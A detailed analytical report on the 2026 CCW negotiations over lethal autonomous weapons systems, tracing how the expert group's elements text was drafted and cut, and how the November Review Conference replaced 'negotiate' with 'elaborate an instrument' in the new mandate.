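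Rosert proposes keeping consensus as the aim but letting two thirds of the CCW's members decide if it fails. This might not have been enough for LAWS. In September 2025, Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025) counted 42 states behind a joint statement, 39 of them parties to the CCW. By August 2026 the number of supporting parties had risen to 66, still short of the 86 needed for two thirds of all 128. If the rule instead required two thirds of the parties present, and 85 attended as in November 2025, 57 votes would be enough, and the supporters could win if they all attended. Some governments that had not declared themselves ready might also have voted in favour or abstained.

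States also do not always vote when the rules allow it. Review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority after a 48-hour delay, but Ebo and Prizeman found that they had never adopted a decision in this way. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without a substantive outcome. The nuclear conferences suggest that the possibility of a vote makes a lone objector more willing to compromise only if that state believes the others would outvote it.

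Ebo and Prizeman also offer narrower reforms. States could require consensus only for substance, which would have made Russia's condition on observers ineffective, provided everyone agreed that observers were a procedural matter. They could also set a lower threshold for political declarations than for outcomes that states must implement at home, and a non-binding set of elements might have qualified for it. The CCW's parties decide by consensus as a long-standing practice, so they would have to adopt either reform that way.

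## How the text was negotiated from March to September 2026

No reform of the consensus rule was on offer in 2026, so Robert in den Bosch, the group's chair, had to find a text that none of the 128 parties would block. He had ten days of formal meetings left, from 2 to 6 March and from 31 August to 4 September. He spent much of the time between the two sessions redrafting and holding informal consultations. He had begun this work before the March session. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online meeting on 28 January at which the chair explained the changes in the December draft to observers.

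### The March session

In March, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, delegations read all five boxes of the December draft between Monday and Wednesday. On Wednesday night the chair, in den Bosch, sent out new versions of the first three, which covered the description of LAWS, the general rules of law, and the prohibitions and human role. Delegations discussed the new Box I on Thursday morning and the new Box III from Thursday afternoon to Friday morning. They also met informally on two evenings, without civil society. Delegations could see within days how the chair had responded to their comments, but the last two boxes got only one reading.

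The main disagreement was whether the text could use concepts absent from existing law. The United States rejected the term "human control" because existing law does not contain it. Pakistan replied that what mattered was whether the safeguards could meet the challenges of this century, not whether the words had appeared in international humanitarian law before. The ICRC wanted the text to explain how the existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and to add specific measures. The dispute resumed in September, mostly as arguments over individual words.

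By Varella's count, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text rose from over 40 on Monday to over 70 by Friday, after a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots still gave the figure as "over 70" in August, so the campaign seems to have won over few more states after March.

At the closing meeting, delegations discussed how to get the text through the final night intact. According to a United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate recalled that at one or two in the morning during the 2023 session, with time running out, delegates were asked "Can you live with it?" and the group deleted almost everything. That is probably an exaggeration, since the 2023 report kept its limits on targets, duration and scope. Belgium shared the worry and warned against a "deleting through consensus spree". It suggested drafting the report to preserve the text without requiring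 every delegation to endorse every word. This was hard to reconcile with the group's mandate, which required consensus on the elements themselves.

Pakistan and Brazil wanted to put the elements in an annex as a separate text, as the group had done with its guiding principles in 2019. Austria leaned toward this option too. Russia wanted the elements in the report's conclusions, without subsections. It also asked for a draft report by the beginning of June, because several ministries in Moscow had to study it and the summer holidays would slow them down.

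In den Bosch accepted that governments needed time. He told delegations that he had only one more chance to revise the whole text, since five days in September would be too short for another overhaul. He also said he did not plan to include recommendations on what should happen after the mandate ended. But if the group could report only that it had held a good discussion, he said, "I would personally see it as a failure".

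### From the April summary to the August suggestions

In den Bosch listed the steps that followed when he opened the last session, according to the United Nations transcript.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Chair's summary of the March session | An informal record of the debate |
| 5 June | Revised rolling text, without boxes | The one full revision promised in March |
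| 19 and 22 June | Informal consultations with the parties | Reactions to the June text |
| 24 June | Informal consultation with observers | The same |
| 7 July | Draft final report | To put the June text into a report, with procedural sections |
| 11 August | Chair's additional suggestions | To explore compromises on disputed paragraphs |
| 14 August | Consultation with the parties | Procedural sections and paragraph 25 (the description of LAWS) |
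| 18 August | Consultation, partly online | Paragraphs 35 to 48 |
| 25 August | Consultation with the parties | The remaining paragraphs |
| 27 August | Chair's letter to delegations | To ask for concrete compromises |

In den Bosch issued the April summary under his own authority, so it needed no approval and the group spent no time negotiating a record of what had been said. In July he put the elements in the conclusions, as Russia had asked, but kept them together in a subsection A, which gave Pakistan and Brazil part of what they wanted. Russia was still objecting to the subsection on 31 August, but it stayed in the final report.

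In den Bosch repeatedly said that the August suggestions did not revise the draft report, which still contained the June text. He probably wanted to protect wording that many states already supported, since delegations could reject a suggestion without damaging the draft. The drawback was that delegations arrived in Geneva with two texts. Brazil, speaking for 39 parties including itself, and Algeria, speaking for the African parties, tied their support to the June version. Türkiye objected to several of the August changes but welcomed others.

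Governments also had less time to study each new version. They received the June text twelve weeks before the last session and the August suggestions less than three weeks before it. The next full draft came a day and a half before the session ended.

### Monday to Wednesday of the last session

In den Bosch skipped the usual round of general statements at the start of the week of 31 August, saying that everybody's positions were well known and there was no time for long conceptual discussions. He planned to discuss paragraph 25 first, then the human role in paragraphs 35 to 38, then everything else, and to circulate a revised report midweek. Pakistan, which was presiding over the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, helped by calling no meetings of the conference that week.

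Russia said that most of the draft was already free of brackets, which mark disputed wording, and that the group needed only "one more small step". Later requests on paragraph 25 suggest that this was optimistic.

The United States, Russia and India still wanted the opening sentence to mention lethal force or death. The United States got "human" changed to "human being", but its request to delete a reference to the characteristics of potential targets was not met. India preferred "designed to" but said this was not a red line. China asked for the most far-reaching changes. It wanted a test of whether a system was designed to kill people, and it wanted to delete the sentence under which a weapon still counts as a LAWS if people have only set its potential targets.

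In den Bosch put a new version of paragraph 25 on the screen that afternoon, which UNODA lists as a separate document. It replaced "functionally integrated" with "operate together". He added "with lethal force" for the states that wanted lethality in the opening sentence. He also added "and the moment of engagement" to the exclusion sentence, because Brazil and others worried about weapons that search for a long time. A weapon would then fall outside the description only if people had determined both its target and the moment of engagement. He gave delegations fifteen minutes and then invited them to tell him "what I have done wrong", according to a United Nations transcript of the session.

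Panama asked what "lethal force" meant, and whether a weapon that took off a civilian's leg without killing them would still count. Russia also found the term undefined. It wanted a reference to death and suggested "with lethal consequences". Austria, Cuba, Ireland and Nigeria objected too. In den Bosch replied that the sub-paragraph on non-lethal use protected Panama's position, and that some delegations could not accept the paragraph without the new words. He said "I'm not asking you to agree with the text" and asked only whether delegations could live with it. This was on the first day of the session. Pakistan remembered the same question from the last night of the talks in 2023.

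China tried again, proposing the words "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It feared that the description would otherwise include systems built to mark targets or light up a battlefield, because they might kill someone in extreme circumstances. In den Bosch replied that the 88-millimetre gun was designed to shoot down aircraft but proved highly effective against tanks.

States also objected to the reference to the moment of engagement. The United Kingdom pointed out that nobody knows in advance exactly when a mine, a loitering munition or even a precision-guided munition will strike, and proposed "circumstances of engagement" instead. On Tuesday morning, according to another United Nations transcript, Israel asked to delete the phrase, arguing that the important question was who had chosen the target. Israel also wanted to replace "can identify" with "to identify", which would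 have weakened the test of capability. China said that the phrase would bring in many weapons that are not autonomous, because passively activated weapons had existed since the First World War. Singapore suggested that personnel should "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack", and South Korea agreed.

Monday's version was a compromise that gave one side a reference to lethality and the other a limit on time, but only the reference to lethality seems to have survived. The adopted opening sentence refers to loss of life, while the exclusion sentence apparently has no condition about time. On Monday, in den Bosch had argued against this kind of wording on death, saying that nobody can know a weapon's result before using it, which is probably why he added a spoken explanation on Friday.

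On Tuesday the group moved on to the human role, which it also discussed in informal evening talks. On Wednesday it discussed legal reviews, testing, bias and accountability. At the request of several states, In den Bosch had given the paragraph on legal reviews the exact wording of Additional Protocol I, according to a United Nations transcript. But Türkiye, which is not a party to the protocol, had already said on Monday that it could not accept language from it. Ukraine hoped the paragraph would help develop a standard on legal reviews.

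Some delegations had also begun proposing to remove whole paragraphs. According to a United Nations transcript, Ukraine said on Wednesday afternoon that it would find this hard to support. Spain did not think it sensible so late in the talks. In den Bosch had expected to hold informal talks on Tuesday and Thursday evenings, but he held them on Wednesday evening as well.

### The revised draft of 3 September

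The secretariat circulated the revised report on Thursday morning. In den Bosch explained the changes, including the removal of the paragraph on making and transferring weapons, then gave delegations until 12:30 to read the report.

He left paragraph 25 out of that afternoon's reading because he was still working on it and did not want delegations to debate it twice. He also left out paragraphs 34 to 37, on the human role and the law that people have to apply. Many delegations regarded these paragraphs as a package, so he moved them to an informal meeting that evening. This made bargaining easier, but as a result the group settled its most disputed wording largely off the public record.

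Because there were 128 delegations, in den Bosch asked them not to use their first reactions to list everything they would have liked. Switzerland called the draft a "possible landing zone", according to the United Nations transcript, although it was less ambitious than Switzerland had hoped. South Korea said the group was no longer almost there but "actually there". France could live with the text as it stood. The United Kingdom found it clearer and more concise but was still studying the changes. Austria called it "a minimum basis for us to move forward". Belgium considered the revised paragraphs far from perfect and said that "the only way to build from here is up". After lunch, Ireland said it was certain that every delegation found the draft insufficient in some way, according to another United Nations transcript.

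Russia and the United States were more reserved. Russia welcomed another step in the right direction, but said that several points needed more work and that it had not yet studied the new passages. The United States still wanted to check how the paragraphs stated the law, and called this check a technical exercise. In den Bosch, himself a lawyer, agreed that they had to get the law right, but added "pas trop de zèle" (not too much zeal).

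A government that accepts a draft on Thursday has less influence over Friday's version than one that is still undecided. Switzerland, Brazil and Belgium tried to keep some influence by warning that they could not accept a further weakening of the text. The warning probably helped them save most of it, but not the wording of the prohibitions, which seems to have changed overnight.

### The stopped clock

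The group did not meet formally on Friday morning. When it came back that afternoon, in den Bosch put the current text on the screen and read his understandings of paragraph 25 into the record. Türkiye then made a statement about the report as a whole.

The report was still not finished. In den Bosch suspended the meeting, proposed to "stop the clock", and asked the parties to return at 7:30 p.m. in another room, according to the United Nations transcript. Stopping the clock is a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting take decisions after its scheduled end as if no time had passed. This was useful because the mandate provided for no further meeting days. The group adopted the report by consensus. Its official date is 4 September, and would have been the same even if delegations had sat past midnight.

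### How Türkiye joined the consensus

Türkiye had intended to speak after the adoption but said that this would not be possible, so it explained beforehand what it would be agreeing to. Most of the reservations in its statement match requests it had made on Monday that were not fully met.

On Monday, Türkiye wanted an explicit clause saying that the elements did not create, alter or expand any state's rights and obligations. It argued that in den Bosch had already said this when explaining the text, that nobody disputed it, and that a written clause would spare delegations from making long national statements. In den Bosch replied that he had said many times that the group was not writing a binding instrument, but he did not promise a clause. States such as Ukraine, which hoped that the text would help to develop the law, had a reason to resist one. On Friday, Türkiye declared on its own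 behalf that the elements did not change any state's rights and obligations, and called the phrase "without prejudging its nature" in the report's recommendations essential.

It also recorded understandings on constant human control, on functions that a person has authorised in advance and on legal reviews, each to address a complaint it had made on Monday. It added that nothing in the report required states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. It called the elements a solid basis for work under a future mandate, but did not want that work to lead to a binding instrument.

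Türkiye thus stayed within the consensus, unlike a state that dissociates itself from part of a text. Its statement does not change the paragraphs the group adopted or oblige anyone else to read them as Türkiye does. But if another government later accuses Türkiye of ignoring the text, Türkiye can answer that it gave its interpretation before the adoption and that nobody contradicted it. Türkiye asked for the statement to go into the record and onto the convention's website, and in den Bosch agreed.

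### The recommendations and the first verdicts

The report recommends to the Review Conference that the parties consider and endorse the elements, without prejudging the nature of an instrument or the result of future discussions. It also recommends that they decide by consensus on the "possible modalities" (practical arrangements) of the group's future work.

In March, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, planned to say nothing about what would happen after the mandate ended. Russia said it would be no tragedy if the report contained no recommendations, while Pakistan wanted clear ones. The second recommendation is modest by Pakistan's standard, because it suggests the group might continue but does not say whether it should negotiate or only discuss. The African parties hoped the report would prepare the way for a negotiating mandate, and it does not rule one out.

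In den Bosch presented the report to the parties the following week at a preparatory meeting for the conference, held from 7 to 9 September according to Reaching Critical Will's *Preparatory Committee for the 2026 CCW Review Conference*. He called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to the United Nations transcript. He said that no delegation had got its preferred outcome and that each felt it had made difficult concessions, but that this was not a loss. The United Kingdom spoke of a significant milestone. China and Russia also welcomed the consensus, and Russia hoped that the conference would endorse the report.

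Austria was less pleased, calling the outcome "quite below our expectations" and complaining of deletions and of late changes by a few delegations. It did not say which delegations or what the changes were.

The record supports much of this complaint. The paragraph on transfers was removed on the second-last day, and the reference to loss of life was added to the opening sentence during the last week. But the demands behind these changes were older, and not all the summer changes favoured the sceptics. Türkiye had complained on Monday that the drafts kept moving from "should" to "must".

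Delegations made some of the deletions Belgium had feared, but most of the structure discussed in March survived, including the description of LAWS, the human role and the measures on testing and accountability. Even Austria called the agreement "no minor feat" after ten years of discussions.

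## What the November 2026 conference put in place of the expired mandate

The expert group's mandate ended when it adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The Fifth Review Conference created the group in 2016, but the group can work only as long as the parties keep renewing its task. In their 2023 decision, reprinted in United Nations (2025), the parties wrote that the group's work "is to continue" and specified what it had to produce. Without a similar decision in November, the group would have had no task and no meetings in 2027.

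The ICRC opposed treating the old mandate as something the parties could simply extend. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate called the mandate "finished, concluded, finalised and done" and described it as an ex-mandate, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

The adopted text remains an official UN document, which governments can quote, ignore or take to another forum. But the group could not improve it without a new mandate, and many delegations thought it needed improving, because more had been cut from it at the end than the draft of 3 September suggested. Brazil said the final version no longer recognised the prohibition on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited, and no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability. Norway regretted the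 loss of the requirement that a person authorise material changes to a weapon's mission, and Ireland regretted the loss of the legal review of modified weapons. The United States also said the group had run out of time on the review of modifications.

If the November conference had failed to agree on a mandate, a later annual meeting of the parties could still have written one, as the 2023 meeting did. But failure would have meant at least a year without talks, and a good argument for taking the subject to another forum. Russia had called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and India had warned against parallel sets of rules, so even the sceptics had a reason to want some mandate. Supporters of a treaty had less reason to accept whatever mandate was offered. Panama doubted that a group repeating the last ten years' discussions was worth its cost, and proposed at most five days of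 meetings if the parties chose to have such a group.

### Discussing, elaborating and negotiating

Under a mandate to discuss, delegations exchange views and report on them, and they succeed if they agree on the report. A mandate to negotiate a protocol commits them to working towards a binding text that the parties can adopt. A mandate to elaborate an instrument falls between the two, because delegations have to write something more complete than a report but have not agreed on its legal status.

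The difference between discussing and negotiating is hard to see in the meeting room. Under the expired mandate, the group was only to "consider and formulate", yet in the last week delegations argued over single words until after the scheduled end, much as they would in a negotiation. Whether the talks are called a negotiation matters more in capitals. A government that agrees to negotiate a protocol has conceded that new law may be needed, and has to explain itself if it then opposes every version. It may also need to give its diplomats new instructions.

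In September, the states that wanted negotiations included Austria, Brazil, Colombia, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, the Philippines and South Africa. Mexico argued that the unresolved points were already clear enough to negotiate. Singapore warned that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities in these weapons stayed out. This is probably the best argument for more discussion, but it assumes those states will eventually be ready to join, and Russia had given no sign of that.

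### The competing proposals

The main proposals differed in how long the work should take and what should come out of it.

| Proposal | Length | Aim | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states, October | One year, with 25 days of meetings | Negotiate a draft protocol in 2027 | Binding |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, 23 October | Two years, with 15 days of meetings in each | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 | Binding |
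| France, Germany and the United Kingdom | No length given in September | Build on the September elements, probably through negotiations | Left open |
| United States | Five years | Do more detailed legal and technical work | Reluctant to make it binding |
| Russia | No length given in September | Keep the group as a forum for discussion | No new restrictions |

The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. According to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), their proposal named no specific prohibitions but required the group to build on the September elements. Løvold reports on the talks in a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Twenty-five days in one year would have been two and a half times the group's previous pace.

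Schialer made his proposal as the incoming chair of the conference committee responsible for LAWS, so it was more an attempt at compromise than a Peruvian national position. His timetable, given in Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), totalled thirty days, the same number the group had under the expired mandate, but over two years instead of three.

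Reports conflict on the positions of Britain, France and Germany. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, lists all three among the countries that advocated a non-binding agreement. But Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises an earlier Guardian article, lists France and Germany, but not Britain, among 50 states that called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate. France had told the parties in September that the new mandate could be to negotiate "a future instrument", and that France would work on any mandate able to win consensus. These accounts would be consistent if the three countries were willing to begin negotiations before deciding the legal form, which is different from wanting a non-binding result.

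The American proposal was the slowest. According to the Guardian, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, it allowed five years to sort out a mandate, and the United States was still reluctant to agree to a binding treaty. In September the United States had justified a long mandate by saying it wanted more sessions each year, subgroups on particular legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges in which states would describe how they apply international humanitarian law (IHL) to these weapons. Such exchanges would be useful under any mandate, because a rule on reviewing software updates, for instance, will work better if its drafters know how armies review them now. But their usefulness does not explain why the work should take five years or why it should not lead to a binding treaty. Five years would have taken the talks to about the time of the next Review Conference.

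Russia said in September that the group "should remain a forum for discussions". India took a similar position but also wanted states to use the meetings to compare how they were carrying out the agreed elements at home.

China's position is less clear. In September it asked only for a mutually acceptable mandate and said it supported the continuous development of rules within the convention. In November, according to the Guardian article that Bot Mutiny summarises, China was among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, along with Iran, Ukraine and European and NATO members. China may have had a narrow protocol in mind. During the expert group's last session it had tried to limit the description of LAWS to weapons designed to kill people, and a binding ban on a very small class of weapons would barely constrain it. Even so, its willingness left the United States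 and Russia more isolated on legal form.

### How many states were ready to negotiate

Campaigners and journalists published many figures for the support behind negotiations, and the figures do not all measure the same thing.

| Date | States | What they had supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42, of which 39 were parties | A joint statement that the draft text was a sufficient basis for negotiations |
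| November 2025 | 44 | The same statement, resubmitted as a working paper |
| August 2026 | Over 70, of which 66 were parties | Negotiations based on the group's text, in any individual or joint statement so far |
| 4 September 2026 | 76, of which 70 were parties | The same |
| 22 October 2026 | 50 | A call for a strict negotiating mandate |
| November 2026 | About 100 | Legally binding rules within a short time, according to Reuters |

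The first figure comes from Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). The working paper by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) added Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria but no longer listed Malawi and Samoa, so 46 states had joined at least one of the two by the end of the year. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 26 new supporters in March and four in September, bringing the total to 76. Automated Decision Research is the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, but its arithmetic is easy to check.

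The total of 76 is cumulative and includes states that spoke only through a group, such as the African parties, and some that had not yet come out in favour of a legally binding instrument. The statements counted referred to drafts from May 2025 to 31 August 2026, before the cuts of the last week. Several supporters, including Ireland and New Zealand, said afterwards that the shorter text was still a good enough basis, but the count does not show how many of the others agreed.

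The fall from 76 to 50 in October does not mean that support had shrunk, because backing a strict mandate commits a government to more than expressing general readiness to negotiate. At the conference, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a clear majority first backed the plan for a protocol by 2028, while only a dozen states supported finishing in one year. Automated Decision Research lists 130 states that have at some point expressed general support for a binding instrument, but some of them are not parties to the convention and had no say in Geneva. The same is true of some of the 163 countries that voted for a General Assembly resolution in late October.

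The 70 parties were about 55 per cent of the 128, but they were less dominant in the debate itself. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 countries that spoke most often in the March session, 13 supported a legally binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

### The dispute over observers

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked adoption of the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes the confrontation to a dispute over observers' rights.

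Russia had given warning at the preparatory meeting in September, when it confirmed the rules of procedure on the same condition it had set for the expert group a week earlier, that non-governmental organisations must not accuse states of anything. According to another United Nations transcript, it said the parties should settle the question before November so that the conference could begin without outstanding procedural issues. It also complained that European Union countries in particular had reacted badly to a constructive compromise from the chair of the annual conference on the CCW's mines protocol.

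The European Union was part of the dispute because it attends as an observer, even though its member states are parties. On the eve of the conference, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU* (2026) reported a dispute over whether and when the EU could speak, with diplomats expecting Russia to object to the practice of letting observer organisations do so.

The parties lost some of their formal meetings to this dispute, which left less time for the conference's other main task, reviewing how the convention and its five protocols are working. They did much of the bargaining over LAWS behind closed doors, where campaigners and the public could not follow it. According to the Guardian article summarised by Bot Mutiny, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair on the last day because several non-member countries had been excluded.

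Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately filibustering, although it has held its position on observers since 2023.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference took up Schialer's plan for a binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold, who followed the changes to the plan over the last two days, its main provisions were in square brackets by Thursday evening, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol". Delegations had also qualified the purpose of the work so heavily that it would mostly clarify or codify existing law, adding new rules only where necessary.

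On Friday afternoon, a new version included a proposal for a "framework protocol". Apparently nobody could explain the term, since the CCW is already a framework to which the parties attach protocols. The talks were due to end at 6 p.m. One diplomat told Reuters that positions were converging, but another called them "very, very entrenched", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, urged the others not to leave empty-handed.

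During the night the supporters of a treaty gave up its legal form in stages. Their proposal went from a framework protocol to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and finally to the same instrument with no presumption that it would be a protocol. In September Switzerland had already said it was open to combining legally and politically binding parts, and Norway had wanted guidelines alongside prohibitions, though both still aimed at a binding instrument.

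At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates had heard that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

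Løvold wants a treaty, and much of this account comes from closed meetings and corridor conversations, but Reuters confirms its outline. The Reuters report, carried by Chronicle.lu as *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), cites diplomats who describe hours of overnight wrangling over a few words, and it attributes the weaker outcome to Russia's opposition.

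Løvold holds both the United States and Russia responsible. The diplomats who spoke to the Guardian distinguished between the two, saying the American delegates had been looking for a way to reach consensus. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the United States wanted an agreement, but not one that committed it to a binding protocol. In September its delegate had already spoken of "the elaboration of an instrument", which is close to what the parties adopted.

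### The new mandate and its timetable

The parties adopted the decision before dawn on Saturday 21 November. It gives the expert group until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

The mandate has changed more than the dispute over the verb suggests. In 2021 the parties asked the group to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". They have now asked for the instrument itself. If the group delivers only another list of elements in 2028, it will not have fulfilled its mandate.

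Neither "elaborate" nor "instrument" rules out a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted a binding treaty five years later. In December 2002 the CCW parties told an earlier expert group to negotiate an instrument on unexploded munitions without specifying that it would be binding, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. But each precedent had something the new mandate lacks. The cybercrime committee knew it was writing a convention. The 2002 group was told to "negotiate" and, more importantly, faced no major power determined to prevent a binding result.

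The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the coming work would establish which weapons IHL prohibits and which ones states may regulate, according to Sputnik's *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Russian state media. This division between prohibition and regulation is the two-tier approach. The parties had removed "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate a few hours earlier, so supporters of the approach will have to defend it again in the group. However, the September elements are organised the same way and are the obvious starting point.

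The September report had also asked the conference to endorse those elements. Russia, India and Norway supported this at the preparatory meeting, while Panama and Mexico spoke of taking note of the elements, which means acknowledging them without approving them. Reuters, the Associated Press and Løvold did not mention an endorsement when they reported the November decision. An endorsement would be mostly symbolic, because the same parties had already accepted the elements by consensus in the expert group.

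The group will work through 2027 and 2028. It can recommend a legal form, but the parties will make the decision. Unless they call a special conference, they will probably do so at their annual meeting in 2028, since the next Review Conference is not due until about 2031. An annual meeting can adopt a protocol, as one did in 2003 for unexploded munitions.

An opponent of binding rules will therefore have at least two chances to stop them, first in the group, which must agree on the text by consensus, and then among the parties, who must agree to make it a protocol. Løvold expects further delaying tactics at the second stage. The group could also agree on a good text that the parties then adopt only as a political declaration, because they cannot agree on anything stronger.

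### The first verdicts

Thöni called the deal a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament and told reporters that diplomacy could still deliver concrete results in a divided world. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, also called it a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. But she acknowledged that the outcome could also be seen less favourably, because Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

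That diplomat's judgement seems about right if the decision is compared with the likely alternatives. A renewed mandate to discuss and no mandate at all were both real possibilities on Friday night. The result looks poorer when compared with what the supporters had asked for.

Verity Coyle, a deputy director working on weapons at Human Rights Watch, said it was disappointing that the conference had not produced the urgent action needed for new rules, according to Sputnik. Her colleague Bonnie Docherty, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months, and dismissed the American five-year proposal. Those two treaties support her point about speed, but the states that negotiated them did not need the consent of the main military powers, whereas the CCW parties do.

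Before the conference, the ICRC had called for a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument in 2027. The decision instead does not mention negotiation, leaves the legal form open and allows an extra year. In September the ICRC had described the expert group's report as a missed opportunity but "far from a dead end", because the missing prohibitions on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people could still come up in negotiations. Under the new mandate, states can propose both prohibitions again, but any one state can block them.

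## How a treaty could be made if consensus fails

The expert group has until 2028 to draw up an instrument, and any one of the 128 parties can block agreement. If that happens, states that want a treaty can call a special conference under Article 8 of the CCW, get the UN General Assembly to open negotiations by vote, or write a treaty among themselves. A treaty made by any of these routes would not bind a state that refuses to join. The routes differ mainly in how many governments are needed to begin and how much an opponent can obstruct the process.

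### A special conference under Article 8

Any party to the CCW can send a written proposal for a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who acts as the convention's depositary (the official who keeps its records and sends out its formal notices). The proposal has to concern a category of conventional weapons that the existing protocols don't cover. The Secretary-General passes it to all the parties and asks whether they want a conference. If a majority of at least 18 parties do, the Secretary-General must call one promptly. With 128 parties, a majority is 65. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) gives this figure and recommends this route if the Review Conference cannot agree to negotiate.

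An Article 8 proposal needs the agreement of 65 parties, a majority of all the parties and not just of those that reply. Not replying therefore has the same effect as refusing, although silence counts as agreement in the expert group.

On paper the 65 parties exist, since Automated Decision Research had counted 70 that were ready to negotiate from the group's text by 4 September 2026. But a government that only let a regional group speak for it may hesitate to sign its own letter asking for a conference that Russia and the United States oppose. It could also easily cite the new mandate as a reason to wait. The proposers would presumably consult other governments first, because opponents could use a request that drew only 50 favourable replies as evidence of weak support.

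Some parties have considered the idea. According to a United Nations transcript, Panama told the preparatory meeting in September that Article 8 was worth exploring, and noted that a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had mentioned it as an option. An opponent might object that autonomy is a capability, not a "category" of weapons, and that the protocol on mines already covers a mine with autonomous functions. This objection became harder to make in September, when no party present blocked a paragraph describing LAWS as a distinct kind of system.

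Article 8 allows states to call the conference without consensus, but does not clearly allow them to adopt the protocol without it. Opponents would insist on the CCW's tradition of consensus. Supporters could cite the UN lawyers' 1995 advice that later conferences may choose another procedure. They could also cite the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a conference adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The dispute would arise on the first day, when the conference had to settle its rules of procedure.

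The Secretary-General would have to invite all states to the conference, including more than 60 UN members outside the CCW, which could participate fully. Egypt, which signed the convention but never ratified it, complained in November that it lacked a seat and would now get one. If the conference decided by vote, the newcomers would probably strengthen the majority for a treaty. If it kept to consensus, supporters would be worse off than they are now, because North Korea, which is not a CCW party, could also block the text.

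A protocol made this way would enter into force six months after 20 states had accepted it, and would bind only the states that accepted it. The main drawback is political, because the sceptics could say that the majority had broken the November bargain and stop cooperating in the expert group. Small delegations would also have to staff both a conference and the expert group on the same subject. If the conference adopted the protocol by vote, some governments might refuse to recognise it as part of the CCW. After a long procedural fight, supporters would then have something close to a separate treaty among themselves.

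### A vote in the UN General Assembly

No single state can block a decision in the General Assembly. Any UN member can propose a resolution that opens negotiations and sets their dates and decision-making rules. The resolution goes first to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, where all 193 members sit, and then to the full Assembly. There it needs a simple majority of those voting for or against, or two thirds if members treat it as an important question of peace and security.

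The resolutions on LAWS have passed easily, but members have used them for much less than this.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | General Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Main request or decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Informal talks in New York in 2025 |
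| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Completion of the expert group's elements |

The committee's first vote was on 1 November 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). A year later, Austria and 27 co-sponsors proposed a resolution. Klare described it in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* as an attempt to advance slow-moving talks. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The 15 states that abstained included China, India, Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania.

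In resolution 80/57 of 1 December 2025, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the UN General Assembly called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". It encouraged states to hold further exchanges but did not say where, and it put the subject on its agenda for 2026. It also noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument and his remark that the work in the CCW was moving in the right direction.

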